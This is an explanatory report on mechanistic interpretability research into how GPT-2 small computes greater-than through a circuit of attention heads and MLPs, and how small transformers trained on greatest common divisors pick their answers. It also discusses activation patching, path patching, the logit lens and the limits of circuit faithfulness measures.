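# How neural networks compute greater-than and the greatest common divisor: what reverse-engineering found

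## The two computations, and what counts as showing that a network performs them

Mechanistic interpretability is research into how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Training adjusts a large number of weights until the outputs are right, so no one writes the procedure the network follows, and the weights have no labels explaining it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the work to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code.

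Arithmetic is a convenient subject for reverse-engineering neural networks because the right answer is exactly defined and researchers can work out beforehand what any proposed procedure should output. This report covers how networks decide which numbers are larger than a given number and how they find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two integers.

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied number comparison in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which any two-digit number above 32 would sensibly complete. Nobody had trained GPT-2 small specifically to compare numbers, so any ability it has to do so came from learning to predict ordinary text.

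The GCD of two integers is the largest whole number that divides both without remainder. For 160 and 120 it is 40, so the fraction 120/160 reduces to 3/4. Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained small networks from scratch on this one task, with pairs of integers as input and their GCD as the target.

The two studies produced different kinds of results, although researchers sometimes cite them together. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024), for example, lists both greater-than and greatest common divisor among the algorithmic tasks that interpretability research had examined. Hanna and colleagues found a circuit: a small part of the network, made of named components and the connections between them, that they claim is enough to produce the behaviour. Charton compared inputs with outputs and found rules that predict the network's answers,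 right or wrong. Charton's study did not locate any components, so the word "circuit" does not apply to what it found.

### Two routes to a greatest common divisor

Euclid's algorithm, from Book VII of the *Elements* (about 300 BC), rests on a single fact. Any number that divides both 160 and 120 also divides their difference, 40. In the other direction, any number that divides both 120 and 40 also divides their sum, 160. The pairs (160, 120) and (120, 40) therefore have exactly the same common divisors, and the smaller pair can stand in for the larger one. Now 40 goes into 120 three times with nothing left over, so 40 is the answer:

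160 = 1 × 120 + 40

120 = 3 × 40 + 0

Clark University's *Proposition 2*, a page of an online edition of Euclid's *Elements*, finds the GCD of 3009 and 884 by repeated subtraction. Taking 884 from 3009 three times leaves 357; taking 357 from 884 twice leaves 170; taking 170 from 357 twice leaves 17. Since 17 divides 170, the GCD is 17. The method finishes unusually quickly for this pair. It doesn't depend on how the numbers are written, and it treats 17 the same way as 2 or 5.

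The other route depends entirely on how the numbers are written. In base 10, every whole number is a multiple of ten plus its last digit. For example, 160 is 10 × 16 + 0. Since 2, 5 and 10 divide 10, they always divide the first part, so the last digit alone determines whether they divide the whole number. By the same argument, the last two digits are enough to test for 4, 20, 25 and 50, which divide 100. Testing for 8 and 40 requires the last three digits.

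Checking the final digit doesn't work for 3 and 7, because they divide no power of 10. For example, 21 and 31 both end in 1, but 3 and 7 both divide 21 and neither divides 31. Checking more of the final digits doesn't help. The school rule for 3 is to add up the digits and see whether 3 divides the total, which requires every digit of the number.

A network that only checked final digits would still give the correct GCD of 160 and 120, which is 40, because 40 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 and final digits in base 10 show divisibility by powers of 2 and 5. Given 21 and 63, whose GCD is 21, it would answer 1, because neither number is even or ends in 0 or 5. A correct answer on the first pair is therefore no evidence that a network uses Euclid's algorithm. Pairs like 21 and 63 are informative because checking final digits gives the wrong answer for them.

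Changing the base is another way to check whether a network carries out Euclid's algorithm. The base is the number whose powers the digits count, and Charton trained networks on integers written in many different bases. In base 30, 160 has the digits 5 and 10, because 160 = 5 × 30 + 10. Since 3 divides 30, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 3, which it doesn't in base 10. A network that carried out Euclid's algorithm would have no obvious reason to get different GCDs right when only the notation changed. The GCDs that Charton's networks got right did change with the base, and Charton concludes that the networks learned a procedure unrelated to Euclid's.

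### The parts of a transformer

Both studies used transformers, the architecture that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as standard in the GPT, Gemini and Claude models. The account below follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

A transformer takes its input as a sequence of tokens, the units in its fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small splits 1732 into two tokens, 17 and 32, so a prompt can stop at "17" and leave the last two digits for the model to predict. Charton's networks use one token per digit, with a plus sign in front of each integer, so the pair (160, 120) takes eight tokens in base 10.

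Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers), which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running sum that every later component takes its input from and adds its output to. Elhage and colleagues think of it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself.

Each layer makes two additions to the stream, the first from its attention heads and the second from its MLP. An attention head assigns a weight to the current position and to every earlier one, collects a weighted mixture of information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and cannot look at any other. It consists of neurons. Each neuron combines the numbers in the stream into a single value, passes that value through a fixed non-linear function,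 and adds its own output vector to the stream, scaled by the result. If x is the stream entering a layer, and one leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, then

m = x + (sum of the head outputs)

x′ = m + MLP(m)

where x′ is the stream that goes on to the next layer.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the stream by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The stream is a sum, and multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding the results. Each logit is therefore also a sum, with one contribution from each head, one from each MLP and one from the original token vector, so it makes sense to ask how much a single component contributes directly to the logit of "33" or "12".

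GPT-2 small makes its prediction at the final "17", several tokens after the "32". An MLP only processes information at its own position, so at least one attention head must carry the start year forward, and any explanation of greater-than that gives no head this job must be wrong. But we can't tell from the architecture alone which of the model's 144 heads and 12 MLPs perform the computation.

Charton's standard network has 4 layers and 8 heads, fewer of each than GPT-2 small. It maps one sequence to another, as a translation system does, whereas GPT-2 small continues a text. The two networks have the same kinds of parts, and Ferrando and colleagues note that most of what they describe for GPT-like models also applies to sequence-to-sequence models.

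### Changing the inside of a network

To show that a component of a network matters, it is better to change it and see what happens than to rely on a probe. A probe is a small auxiliary model that a researcher can train, for example, to recover the start year from the vectors inside GPT-2 small. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but Hanna and colleagues point out that a probe can extract information that doesn't affect the network's output.

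Ablation is a blunt test of whether a network's behaviour depends on a component. The researcher replaces the component's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and checks whether the behaviour breaks. But zero has no special meaning inside a network, and setting an output to zero may put later components in a state that no real input would produce. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for studying models that score text, still gives this warning about zero ablation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites earlier work that raises a similar objection to using averages.

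Patching avoids some of this by taking the replacement from a real run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) sets out the steps. For the war sentence, a researcher would run the network with 1701 as the start year and save the internal values, then run it again with 1732 but overwrite one component's output with its saved value. The researcher would then check whether probability has shifted towards years from 02 to 32, which would be right for 1701 and wrong for 1732, and repeat the test for every component of interest.

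The two sentences differ only in the start year, so the experiment picks out components that respond to the start year. A component that responds only to the need for a year would produce the same output in both runs, so patching it would change nothing, even though it may be essential. A patching result always concerns the difference between the two inputs, so the choice of the second input deserves as much attention as the choice of component.

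Ordinary patching also lets a change spread to everything downstream; a refinement called path patching confines it to chosen connections.

### Sufficiency and necessity

A part of a network is sufficient for a behaviour if it can produce the behaviour alone, and necessary if the behaviour fails without it. Patching tests these claims separately. To test necessity, researchers run the network on the normal input but replace that part's values with those from a corrupted input. To test sufficiency, they run the network on the corrupted input and restore the normal values in that part only.

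Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that the necessity and sufficiency tests can identify different components. If component C needs the right output from both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so the necessity test finds both. The sufficiency test misses them, because restoring one leaves the other corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, the necessity test misses both, because corrupting one does no harm while the other is intact. The sufficiency test now finds them, since restoring either one repairs the output.

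The second arrangement occurs in real language models. Researchers have found backup heads, which are idle until another head stops working and then take over most of its contribution. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. Corrupting the main head in such a network makes that head look much less important than it is.

Restoring a single component can also mislead. If restoring one neuron near the output brings the behaviour back, that neuron does not necessarily perform the whole computation, because its restored value depends on earlier components, possibly including a head several layers before it.

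Tests of a whole circuit are more demanding. Researchers give the circuit the normal input and the rest of the network corrupted input, then check whether the behaviour survives. They then swap the inputs and check again. Hanna and colleagues ran both tests and describe their circuit as mostly sufficient and also necessary. They define a circuit as a minimal part of the network that suffices for the task, but neither test shows that no smaller part would suffice. Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers typically don't claim their circuits are minimal. They also stress that patching supports conclusions only about the kinds of prompt used in the experiment.

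### The kinds of evidence

The evidence for the greater-than circuit comes from interventions on a trained model, in which researchers chose what to patch. This method can link a specific attention head or MLP to a behaviour. But it is slow, and researchers who expect a certain structure may stop looking once they find it.

Automated search uses a program to select the connections that belong to the circuit. The method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* starts at the output, patches each incoming connection, and keeps those that make a difference. It then repeats this for the components those connections come from, until it reaches the input. The user still has to supply a set of prompts and a measure of success, and the resulting circuit depends on both.

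Heads and neurons may also be the wrong units to study. Some researchers train a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to express a network's internal values as combinations of a few learned features, and then look for circuits among those features. The second model may not reproduce the first faithfully, a problem that doesn't arise when patching a head.

Comparing models can show whether other networks solve the problem the same way. GPT-2 small is only one network, and a tiny one by present standards, so a circuit found there could be an accident of its training.

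A proof from the network's weights is the strictest kind of evidence. Researchers reason from the weights to a guarantee about how often the network is right over every input the proof covers, which experiments on samples cannot give.

Charton's evidence comes from controlled training and the analysis of outputs. Because a program generates all the examples, the experimenter can change the base or the mix of easy and hard pairs and train again, which is impractical with a language model that someone else has trained on web text. The inputs run up to one million, so there are about 10¹² possible pairs, and hardly any test pair will have occurred in training. Charton tested about a thousand pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100 and found that most of the networks output the largest number on a learned list that divides both inputs. This rule predicts the networks' mistakes as well as their correct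 answers, which is strong evidence of which function they compute but weaker evidence of how they compute it. In base 2, for example, a network could count the zeros at the end of each integer or store a table of common endings, and its answers might be the same either way. Telling these two methods apart requires examining the network's internals.

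## Finding and testing the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small

### The year-span task

Hanna and colleagues built their main test sentences from one template, "The NOUN lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX". XX stands for the century and YY for the last two digits of the start year, and the model has to supply the last two digits of the end year. Only numbers above YY count as right, so YY itself is wrong, even though a real war can end in the year it began. The answer is a single token, so the model produces it in one run.

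They filled the noun slot with 120 words for things that can last for some time, such as "siege", "dynasty", "pilgrimage" and "coma". They picked these words using FrameNet, a database that groups English words by the kind of situation they describe.

The researchers had to choose the years more carefully because of how GPT-2 small splits text into tokens. It uses byte-pair encoding, which gives frequent strings of characters their own token. Common years, such as multiples of 100 and those of the twentieth century, are single tokens, while rarer years split into two. In ordinary text, 1700 is always one token and never "17" followed by "00", so a low probability for "00" after "17" would reflect tokenisation rather than a comparison of numbers. The researchers therefore excluded every single-token year. They also dropped the lowest and highest remaining year of each century as start years,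 so that each sentence has at least one right answer and one wrong answer that could occur in ordinary text. This left start years ending in 02 to 98.

The paper's two descriptions of the pool of start years don't quite agree. It gives the centuries as 11 to 17, which allows at most 7 × 97 = 679 start years, but it also mentions drawing from 768 valid years between 1000 and 1899. The discrepancy probably matters little, since the results average over centuries.

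Hanna and colleagues then ran the model on 10,000 sentences, each with a random noun and start year, and averaged its output probabilities for each value of YY. The averages are low for years up to and including YY and rise sharply just after it. They fall again 15 to 20 years after YY, which the researchers suggest reflects how long wars, dynasties and pilgrimages last in GPT-2's training text. The model's most likely answer was right every time, and 98.6% of its five most likely answers were right.

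Accuracy is therefore a poor tool for finding the parts responsible. Disabling one component could shift a good deal of probability towards wrong years without changing the top answer. The main measure is instead the probability difference, where p(y) is the probability the model gives to the two-digit ending y:

probability difference = (sum of p(y) for y > YY) − (sum of p(y) for y ≤ YY)

The score ranges from −1, when all the probability is on invalid years, to 1, when all of it is on valid ones. Probability on anything other than a two-digit number counts towards neither sum, which pulls the score towards zero. GPT-2 small averages 0.817, or 81.7%, with a standard deviation of 19.3%. If the model put all its probability on two-digit numbers, this average would mean about 91% on valid years and 9% on invalid ones. Giving all hundred endings the same probability would score about −2% on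 average.

A model could get a perfect probability difference without using the start year at all, simply by always answering 99, which is valid for every start year from 02 to 98. The researchers therefore added a measure that depends on where the boundary falls:

cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

For a war that began in 1732, the score is the probability of 33 minus the probability of 31. A model that always answered 99 would score zero for every start year except 98. GPT-2 small averages 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.2%. The average is low because the model spreads its probability over many valid years. If it split all its probability equally among the next twenty years, each would get only 5%.

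### Path patching

Suppose that ordinary patching of MLP 10 damages the model's answers. The output of MLP 10 might raise the logits of valid years directly, or it might matter only because MLP 11 uses it. Ordinary patching can't separate these explanations, because the change reaches the logits by both routes at once. Path patching can, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for finding out whether one component affects another directly or only through a third.

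For every test sentence, Hanna and colleagues made a partner sentence by replacing the last two digits of the start year with 01, so 1732 becomes 1701. A component that raises the logits of years above 32 on the original sentence should raise the logits of years above 01 on the partner, including 02 to 32, which are all wrong for 1732.

To measure the direct effect of MLP 10 on the logits, one runs the model on both sentences and saves the outputs. Then one takes the final residual stream from the 1732 run, call it r, and swaps a single term in the sum:

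r′ = r − (output of MLP 10 on 1732) + (output of MLP 10 on 1701)

The model computes its logits from r′. MLP 11's contribution stays the same because MLP 11 has already run on the normal output of MLP 10. Any fall in the probability difference must come from the direct path, which the researchers write as (MLP 10, logits).

Longer paths take one more step. To test whether attention layer 10 matters through MLP 10, one changes the input to MLP 10. If s is the stream that MLP 10 normally reads, its altered output is

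m* = MLP 10 applied to [s − (output of attention 10 on 1732) + (output of attention 10 on 1701)]

and m* then takes the place of MLP 10's normal output in the final stream. The direct contribution of attention layer 10 to the logits keeps its normal value. To include the route through MLP 11 as well, one also gives m* to MLP 11 and lets it recompute.

Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022 while studying a different circuit in GPT-2 small. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned it into a general method for testing claims about any set of paths. Their example is a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream:

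G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each route from input to output. Numbering the four copies makes it possible to give each route its own input:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If f₁ does not use f₀'s output, changing x₃ alone should not change the result. To test a whole circuit in the same way, researchers use the original sentence as the input to every path in the circuit and the altered sentence as the input to every other path.

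### Searching backwards from the logits

The researchers started their search at the output. The final stream is the sum of the original vector for the last token, "17", and a term from each head and MLP. The original vector contains nothing about YY, so they ignored it and tested the 156 heads and MLPs one at a time. They patched only at the final position, since a component at an earlier position can't affect this prediction directly. To save computing time, they used a smaller set of 490 sentences, about five for each start year.

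After each patch, they measured how much the probability difference had changed. They then took the components that mattered most and looked for the components that fed into them, working backward from the latest ones in the network. In the table, a9.h1 means head 1 of layer 9. Layers are numbered from 0, so MLP 11 is in the last layer.

| Searching for inputs to | Paths patched for each candidate C | Strongest contributors |
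|---|---|---|
| the logits | (C, logits) | MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11; a9.h1 |
| MLP 11 | (C, MLP 11, logits) | MLPs 8, 9 and 10 |
| MLP 10 | (C, MLP 10, logits) and (C, MLP 10, MLP 11, logits) | MLPs 8 and 9 |
| MLP 9 | all paths from MLP 9 through the circuit | MLP 8; a9.h1 |
| MLP 8 | all paths from MLP 8 through the circuit | a8.h11, a8.h8, a7.h10, a6.h9, a5.h5, a5.h1 |

The order of the tests matters because MLP 10 affects the logits both directly and through MLP 11. A fair test of what feeds MLP 10 has to patch both routes together, and the researchers could do this only after establishing that MLP 11 belonged to the circuit. The number of routes doubles with each earlier MLP. Counting only direct routes and routes through later MLPs, MLP 9 has four routes to the logits and MLP 8 has eight.

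The last two steps added the heads that bring the start year to the MLPs. Many of these heads also affected the logits directly, though more weakly than the MLPs did, so the researchers added those direct connections too.

The resulting circuit has eleven of the 156 components:

- MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11
- heads a9.h1, a8.h11, a8.h8, a7.h10, a6.h9, a5.h5 and a5.h1

The heads carry the start year to the final position, and the MLPs turn it into higher logits for later years. Some figure captions name heads a7.h11 and a8.h10 instead of a7.h10 and a8.h11. These look like mistakes, because an appendix lists a7.h11 among the heads outside the original circuit.

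The search relied on judgement at several points. Hanna and colleagues kept components whose patching changed performance "significantly", but they gave no numerical threshold and worked from heatmaps of the effects. They also did not trace what feeds a9.h1, explaining that the heads do a different job from the MLPs and are more complicated to trace. Patching one component at a time can also miss components that compensate for each other.

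### Running the circuit alone, and disabling it

To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues returned to the full set of 10,000 sentences and gave most of the model the 01 version of each. Only the paths in the circuit carried information from the normal sentence. MLP 9, for example, received normal contributions from MLP 8 and the circuit's heads, but the rest of its input came from the 01 run.

The probability difference was 72.7%, compared with 81.7% for the intact model. The researchers report this as 89.5% of the original performance, though dividing the printed figures gives 89.0%. The eleven components preserve most of the behaviour when the rest of the network is given the wrong start year.

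Cutoff sharpness rose from 6.0% in GPT-2 small to 8% in the circuit, so the circuit has a sharper boundary at the start year than the full model. This counts as an error because the circuit is meant to reproduce the model, including its flaws. Something outside the circuit must normally blur that boundary.

They then reversed the inputs, giving the circuit the 01 sentences and the rest of the model the normal ones. The probability difference fell to −36.6%, so invalid years received more probability than valid ones. A model with no information about the start year would score close to zero. The score is well below that because the circuit still passes on the wrong start year. If the real start year is 60, a circuit given 01 favours years from 02 onwards, including the invalid years 02 to 60.

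This result is good evidence that the model's answer follows the start year given to the circuit, even when the rest of the network receives the correct year. The exact size of the drop is harder to interpret. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) later found that giving altered inputs to the entire model did less damage than giving them to the circuit alone. It also found that about half of the circuit's connections could be removed without making it less faithful.

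To check whether any eleven components from the later layers would do as well, Hanna and colleagues tested other circuits of similar size and location. Circuits that shared no heads or no MLPs with the original performed very poorly, because no path remained from the start year to the logits. When at least one path remained, performance improved with each additional shared component, and sharing MLPs helped most. The paper describes these results only in words, without scores.

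### Extending the circuit back to the start year

In the tests above, all seven heads ran on the normal sentence, as did everything earlier in the network that they depend on. The 72.7% result therefore doesn't show how the start year reaches the heads.

Hanna and colleagues addressed this in an appendix. A head weights each earlier position by comparing the current position's query vector with the earlier position's key vector. It then brings forward the earlier position's value vector in proportion to that weight. The researchers expected the weights to be similar in every sentence, since the heads should always attend to the start year, in which case only the values would matter.

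The expectation was only roughly right. The heads attend more strongly to some start years than to others, and rather weakly to 01. Replacing a head's whole output with its 01 version therefore changes both which year the head carries and how strongly it carries it. Patching the queries and keys with 01 inputs reduced the circuit's performance by 15%, whereas patching the values destroyed it.

They then used the same backward method to find the components that shape the values at the start year's position. The main contributors were MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in the first layer, a0.h1, a0.h3 and a0.h5. Each of the four MLPs uses a0.h1 and the MLPs before it, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1, and MLP 0 seems to depend mainly on the token's own vector.

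With these additions the circuit runs from the input to the output, using eight MLPs and ten heads. Its probability difference was 71.5%, which is 98.3% of the smaller circuit's score, so specifying where the heads get their information barely lowered the main measure. Its cutoff sharpness was 10.5%, even further from the intact model's 6.0% than the smaller circuit's was. The researchers computed the queries from normal input throughout this test, so they have not identified the components that make the heads attend to the start year.

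### Why 01 is a demanding control, and where it is weak

In the circuit-only test, the 01 sentences make all 145 components outside the circuit behave as if a war that began in 1760 had begun in 1701. If the researchers had missed an important component, it would push probability towards wrong years such as 10 or 20 and lower the score. The circuit still reaches 72.7%. Setting the outside components to zero would have been an easier test, because it would only have removed information without supplying any contrary information.

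The 01 sentences also keep the network in a normal state. Each is an ordinary English sentence of the same length as the original, with one token changed, and contains the same kind of problem with a different answer. Hanna and colleagues recommend these properties for altered inputs in general.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) shows that which heads are found can depend heavily on how the start year is corrupted. In 300 year-span sentences, Zhang and Nanda either replaced the year's last two digits with 01 or added random noise to the vector for those digits. They then restored one head at a time to its normal output and listed the heads with unusually large effects. When they measured effects on the logits, they found four of the circuit's seven heads with 01 (a6.h9, a7.h10, a8.h11 and a9.h1) and only two with noise.

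They describe the results with noise as extremely noisy and mostly different from those with 01, and they suspect that noise puts the network into states that real text never produces. Their own lists of heads are less one-sided than this suggests. When they measured the effect on probabilities instead, noise picked out five of the circuit's heads, along with several others, and 01 picked out three. The experiment clearly shows that a quick scan of single heads gives different results under different settings, and no setting they tried recovered all seven heads. Hanna and colleagues needed the slower path-by-path search to find the rest.

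The 01 control is also less demanding when the start year is early in the century. If a war began in 1790, replacing 90 with 01 makes 89 more endings valid, from 02 to 90. If it began in 1705, the replacement adds only four. A component that works badly for early start years would therefore hardly affect the score.

Patching also misses any component that raises the logits of late years in every sentence, even though such a component helps the model score well whenever the start year is late. This is because every end year that is valid for 1732 is also valid for 1701, so the two sentences differ only in which early years they rule out.

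A different kind of replacement could have produced a somewhat different circuit, or a different score for the same one. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identify six choices behind any test of this kind, including what to substitute, at which token positions, and whether to replace whole components or only particular connections. No two of the seven studies they compared made all six choices the same way. They also re-tested a GPT-2 small circuit that completes sentences with the right person's name. Its published score was 87%, but under other reasonable settings it scored above 100% or below 0%. The greater-than circuit was not one of their case studies, so their results don't show that its 89% score is equally sensitive to these choices, but that score was also measured under only one set of them.

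### What averaging can hide

The 89% is also the circuit's mean probability difference divided by the model's, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the model scores 90% on one sentence and 30% on another, while the circuit scores 60% on both. The model and the circuit both average 60%, so the circuit appears to recover 100% of the performance, although it is off by 30 points on each sentence. Computing the ratio for each sentence and then averaging gives (67% + 200%) / 2, or about 133%. For the name-completing circuit, Miller and colleagues found that averaging the ratios in this way raised the score substantially, and that scores on individual sentences varied widely even when the average looked good.

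This is worth taking seriously for the year-span task because the intact model's score varies from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of 19.3%. Hanna and colleagues show the circuit's average output separately for each start year, and the boundary is visible in those averages, so the overall figure does not come from a few favourable years. But the averages still combine different nouns and centuries.

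Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid cancellation by averaging the absolute gap between circuit and model across inputs. In the example above, this gives 30 points instead of zero. They note that this average can still be small when the gap is very large on a few inputs, and that the largest gap may be a better measure where rare failures matter. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the largest gaps between the greater-than circuit and the model, and found them where a late start year was paired with an early replacement such as 01. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit's most likely answer was the same as the model's.

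## What the heads, layers and neurons of the circuit do

Path patching identified eleven components that GPT-2 small relies on for the year-span task. A component's effect on the score doesn't show what it adds to the residual stream, so Hanna and colleagues used the logit lens, which translates a component's output into the tokens it promotes or suppresses.

### The logit lens and its weakness

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 post called *interpreting GPT*. GPT-2 multiplies the residual stream by its output matrix only after the last layer, but a researcher can do the same multiplication after any earlier layer to see which tokens score highest at that point. In nostalgebraist's examples, the early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, and the middle layers often came close to the final prediction. According to the post, the lens gives only a partial picture,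 because the stream may also hold information that doesn't correspond to any token.

Hanna and colleagues applied the lens to single components. The product hU of a head's output h and the output matrix U gives one number for each token in the vocabulary, which is positive if the head raises that token's logit and negative if it lowers it. They plotted these numbers as heatmaps, with a row for each start year and a column for each possible end year. A component that copies the start year produces a diagonal line, while one that favours every later year fills the triangle on one side of the diagonal.

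The weakness of the method is layer normalisation. Before GPT-2 multiplies the final stream by U, it divides the stream by its own standard deviation, σ, which depends on every component at once. Let r be the final stream and c the output of one component. Leaving aside some fixed constants and the subtraction of the mean, removing c lowers the logits by

rU/σ(r) − (r − c)U/σ(r − c) = cU/σ(r − c) + rU × [1/σ(r) − 1/σ(r − c)]

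The first term on the right is the logit lens reading, cU, on a different scale. The second term, which the logit lens omits, arises because removing one component changes σ and so rescales the contributions of all the others.

The error can be large. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested a slightly more careful version of the lens, which uses σ from the intact run, on GPT-2 small with 1,000 passages of ordinary text. They compared its estimate of each attention head's effect on the logit of the correct next token with the true effect of removing that head. The average error was 49% of the average true effect. When they fine-tuned the model to work without layer normalisation, the error fell to zero.

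Hanna and colleagues checked their logit lens readings by measuring direct effects. They recorded the intact model's logits for the years, patched the direct path from a component to the logits with the 01 sentences, and subtracted the new logits from the old ones. Both sets of logits had gone through layer normalisation, so the difference includes its influence. For the most important neurons of MLP 10, the heatmaps showed essentially the same patterns as the logit lens and differed only in magnitude. The researchers say the same holds for whole heads and MLPs, though they print the comparison only for neurons. Their conclusions depend on the shapes of the patterns, so the error that Baroni and colleagues measured matters less for them than it would for claims about exact magnitudes.

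### The heads copy the start year

At the final "17", the circuit's heads attend to the last two digits of the start year. The logit lens heatmaps show a diagonal. Given 1732, for example, a head raises the logit of "32" more than that of any other token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the heads identify the start year and copy it to the final position, where the MLPs can use it. They print these heatmaps for only two of the seven heads, probably a7.h10 and a8.h11.

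Copying alone would give an invalid end year, but it is the expected behavior of a common type of attention head called an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that if token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, the head attends to B and raises its logit when A appears again. The year-span sentence has this pattern, with "17" followed by "32" and then "17" again.

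Other research supports this reading for four of the seven heads. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) assigns possible roles to heads in GPT-2 small, based on the ten learned features most strongly associated with each head. It lists a5.h1, a5.h5, a6.h9 and a7.h10 as induction heads. a5.h1 responds mainly when a longer stretch of text repeats, while a5.h5 responds to even one repeated token. The year-span sentence could plausibly activate both, since it repeats "the year 17". The paper also links a8.h8 to comparisons of quantity or time. It describes its method as a rough heuristic, because a head with several roles can appear to have only the most obvious one.

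So at least these four heads in the circuit seem to do general copying, which GPT-2 uses for all kinds of repeated text, not just numbers.

Head a9.h1 may do something different. It was the only head among the strongest direct contributors to the logits, which is odd if it only promotes an invalid year. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, found the same head when studying how GPT-2 small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. In their prompts, such as a list of people born in February, March and April, a9.h1 attends strongly to the latest item and seems to help promote the next one. Removing it from their circuit reduced performance by 28% to 43%, depending on the type of sequence.

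*Successor Heads* (2023) calls heads that behave like this "successor heads". Given "Monday", a successor head raises the logit of "Tuesday" more than that of any other day, and it does the equivalent for more than half of the items in a set of ordered lists. If a9.h1 treats years the same way, it would raise the logit of "33" after 1732, which is a valid answer. That would explain its direct effect on the logits, but this is a guess because Hanna and colleagues don't show its logit lens heatmap.

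### The MLPs favour later years

The logit lens shows that MLPs 9 and 10 both raise the logits of all years later than the start year, whatever the start year is. MLP 11 raises the logits of only about the first 50 years after it, and Hanna and colleagues suggest that this imposes a maximum length on the event. This can't fully explain how GPT-2 limits durations, because the model's probabilities already fall after 15 to 20 years.

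Like the heads' heatmaps, MLP 8's heatmap shows only a diagonal, with no such triangle. Hanna and colleagues suspected that MLP 8 matters mainly because later MLPs use its output, so they separately patched its direct path to the logits and its indirect paths through other MLPs. They did the same for MLPs 9 and 10.

| Component | Drop when patching the direct path | Drop when patching the indirect paths |
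|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 is in the last layer, so all of its effect is direct. The earlier an MLP is, the more it acts through later ones, and MLP 8's indirect effect is almost three times its direct effect. It is unclear what MLP 8 passes on. The later MLPs may use parts of its output that correspond to no token, which the logit lens can't reveal.

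Hanna and colleagues conclude that MLPs 9, 10 and 11 compute greater-than together, in steps, each adding its own approximation to the sum. Lan and colleagues found that removing MLP 9 reduced performance by more than 90% on sequences of numerals, number words and months alike. They propose that MLP 9 is mainly responsible for finding the next item.

### Why greater-than takes many neurons

To see how an MLP could produce such a pattern, the researchers looked inside MLP 10, which has 3,072 neurons. A neuron's direct contribution to the logits is

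contribution = a × (wU)

where a is the neuron's activation, a single number that depends on the sentence, and w is its output vector, which training has fixed. The product wU is therefore a fixed pattern over the possible end years. A different start year can make the pattern stronger or weaker, but it can't change its shape.

To compute greater-than, the shape of the output has to change with the start year, because the boundary between wrong and right endings moves. Suppose a neuron's pattern raises 70 well above 30. This helps for a war that began in 1750, because 30 is wrong and 70 is right. For a war that began in 1710, both are right, and the boundary has to fall between 10 and 11. The neuron can switch off for 1710, but then it does nothing to mark the new boundary. A single pattern with one step can't put that step at 50 for one sentence and at 10 for another.

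Several neurons can compute greater-than when their outputs are added together. The neurons in the following toy example are invented, not found in GPT-2. Suppose there are only four years, 1 to 4, and four neurons, and all logits start at zero. Neuron k fires when the start year is at least k, and it then subtracts 1 from the logit of end year k.

| Start year | Neurons that fire | Logit of year 1 | Logit of year 2 | Logit of year 3 | Logit of year 4 |
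|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Start year 4 is missing because it would have no valid answer. In every row, the invalid years have a logit of −1 and the valid ones have a logit of 0. Each neuron handles only one end year, and adding the neurons' outputs puts the boundary between invalid and valid years in the right place.

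With a start year of 2, softmax gives the two valid years 73% of the probability, so the probability difference is 46%. If each neuron subtracted 5 instead of 1, the difference would be about 99%. The toy example also shows how path patching identifies a neuron. Feeding neuron 2 the start year 1 switches it off, so year 2 becomes as likely as each valid year and the probability difference falls from 46% to 19%.

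The real neurons are less tidy. When Hanna and colleagues patched the direct contribution of each neuron in MLP 10 separately, most had almost no effect on the score. The heatmaps of the ten most important ones vary a good deal:

- The third most important neuron contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 but has a distinct pattern for the others.
- The fourth raises late end years whatever the start year. Its activation must still vary somewhat, or patching it with 01 would have made no difference.
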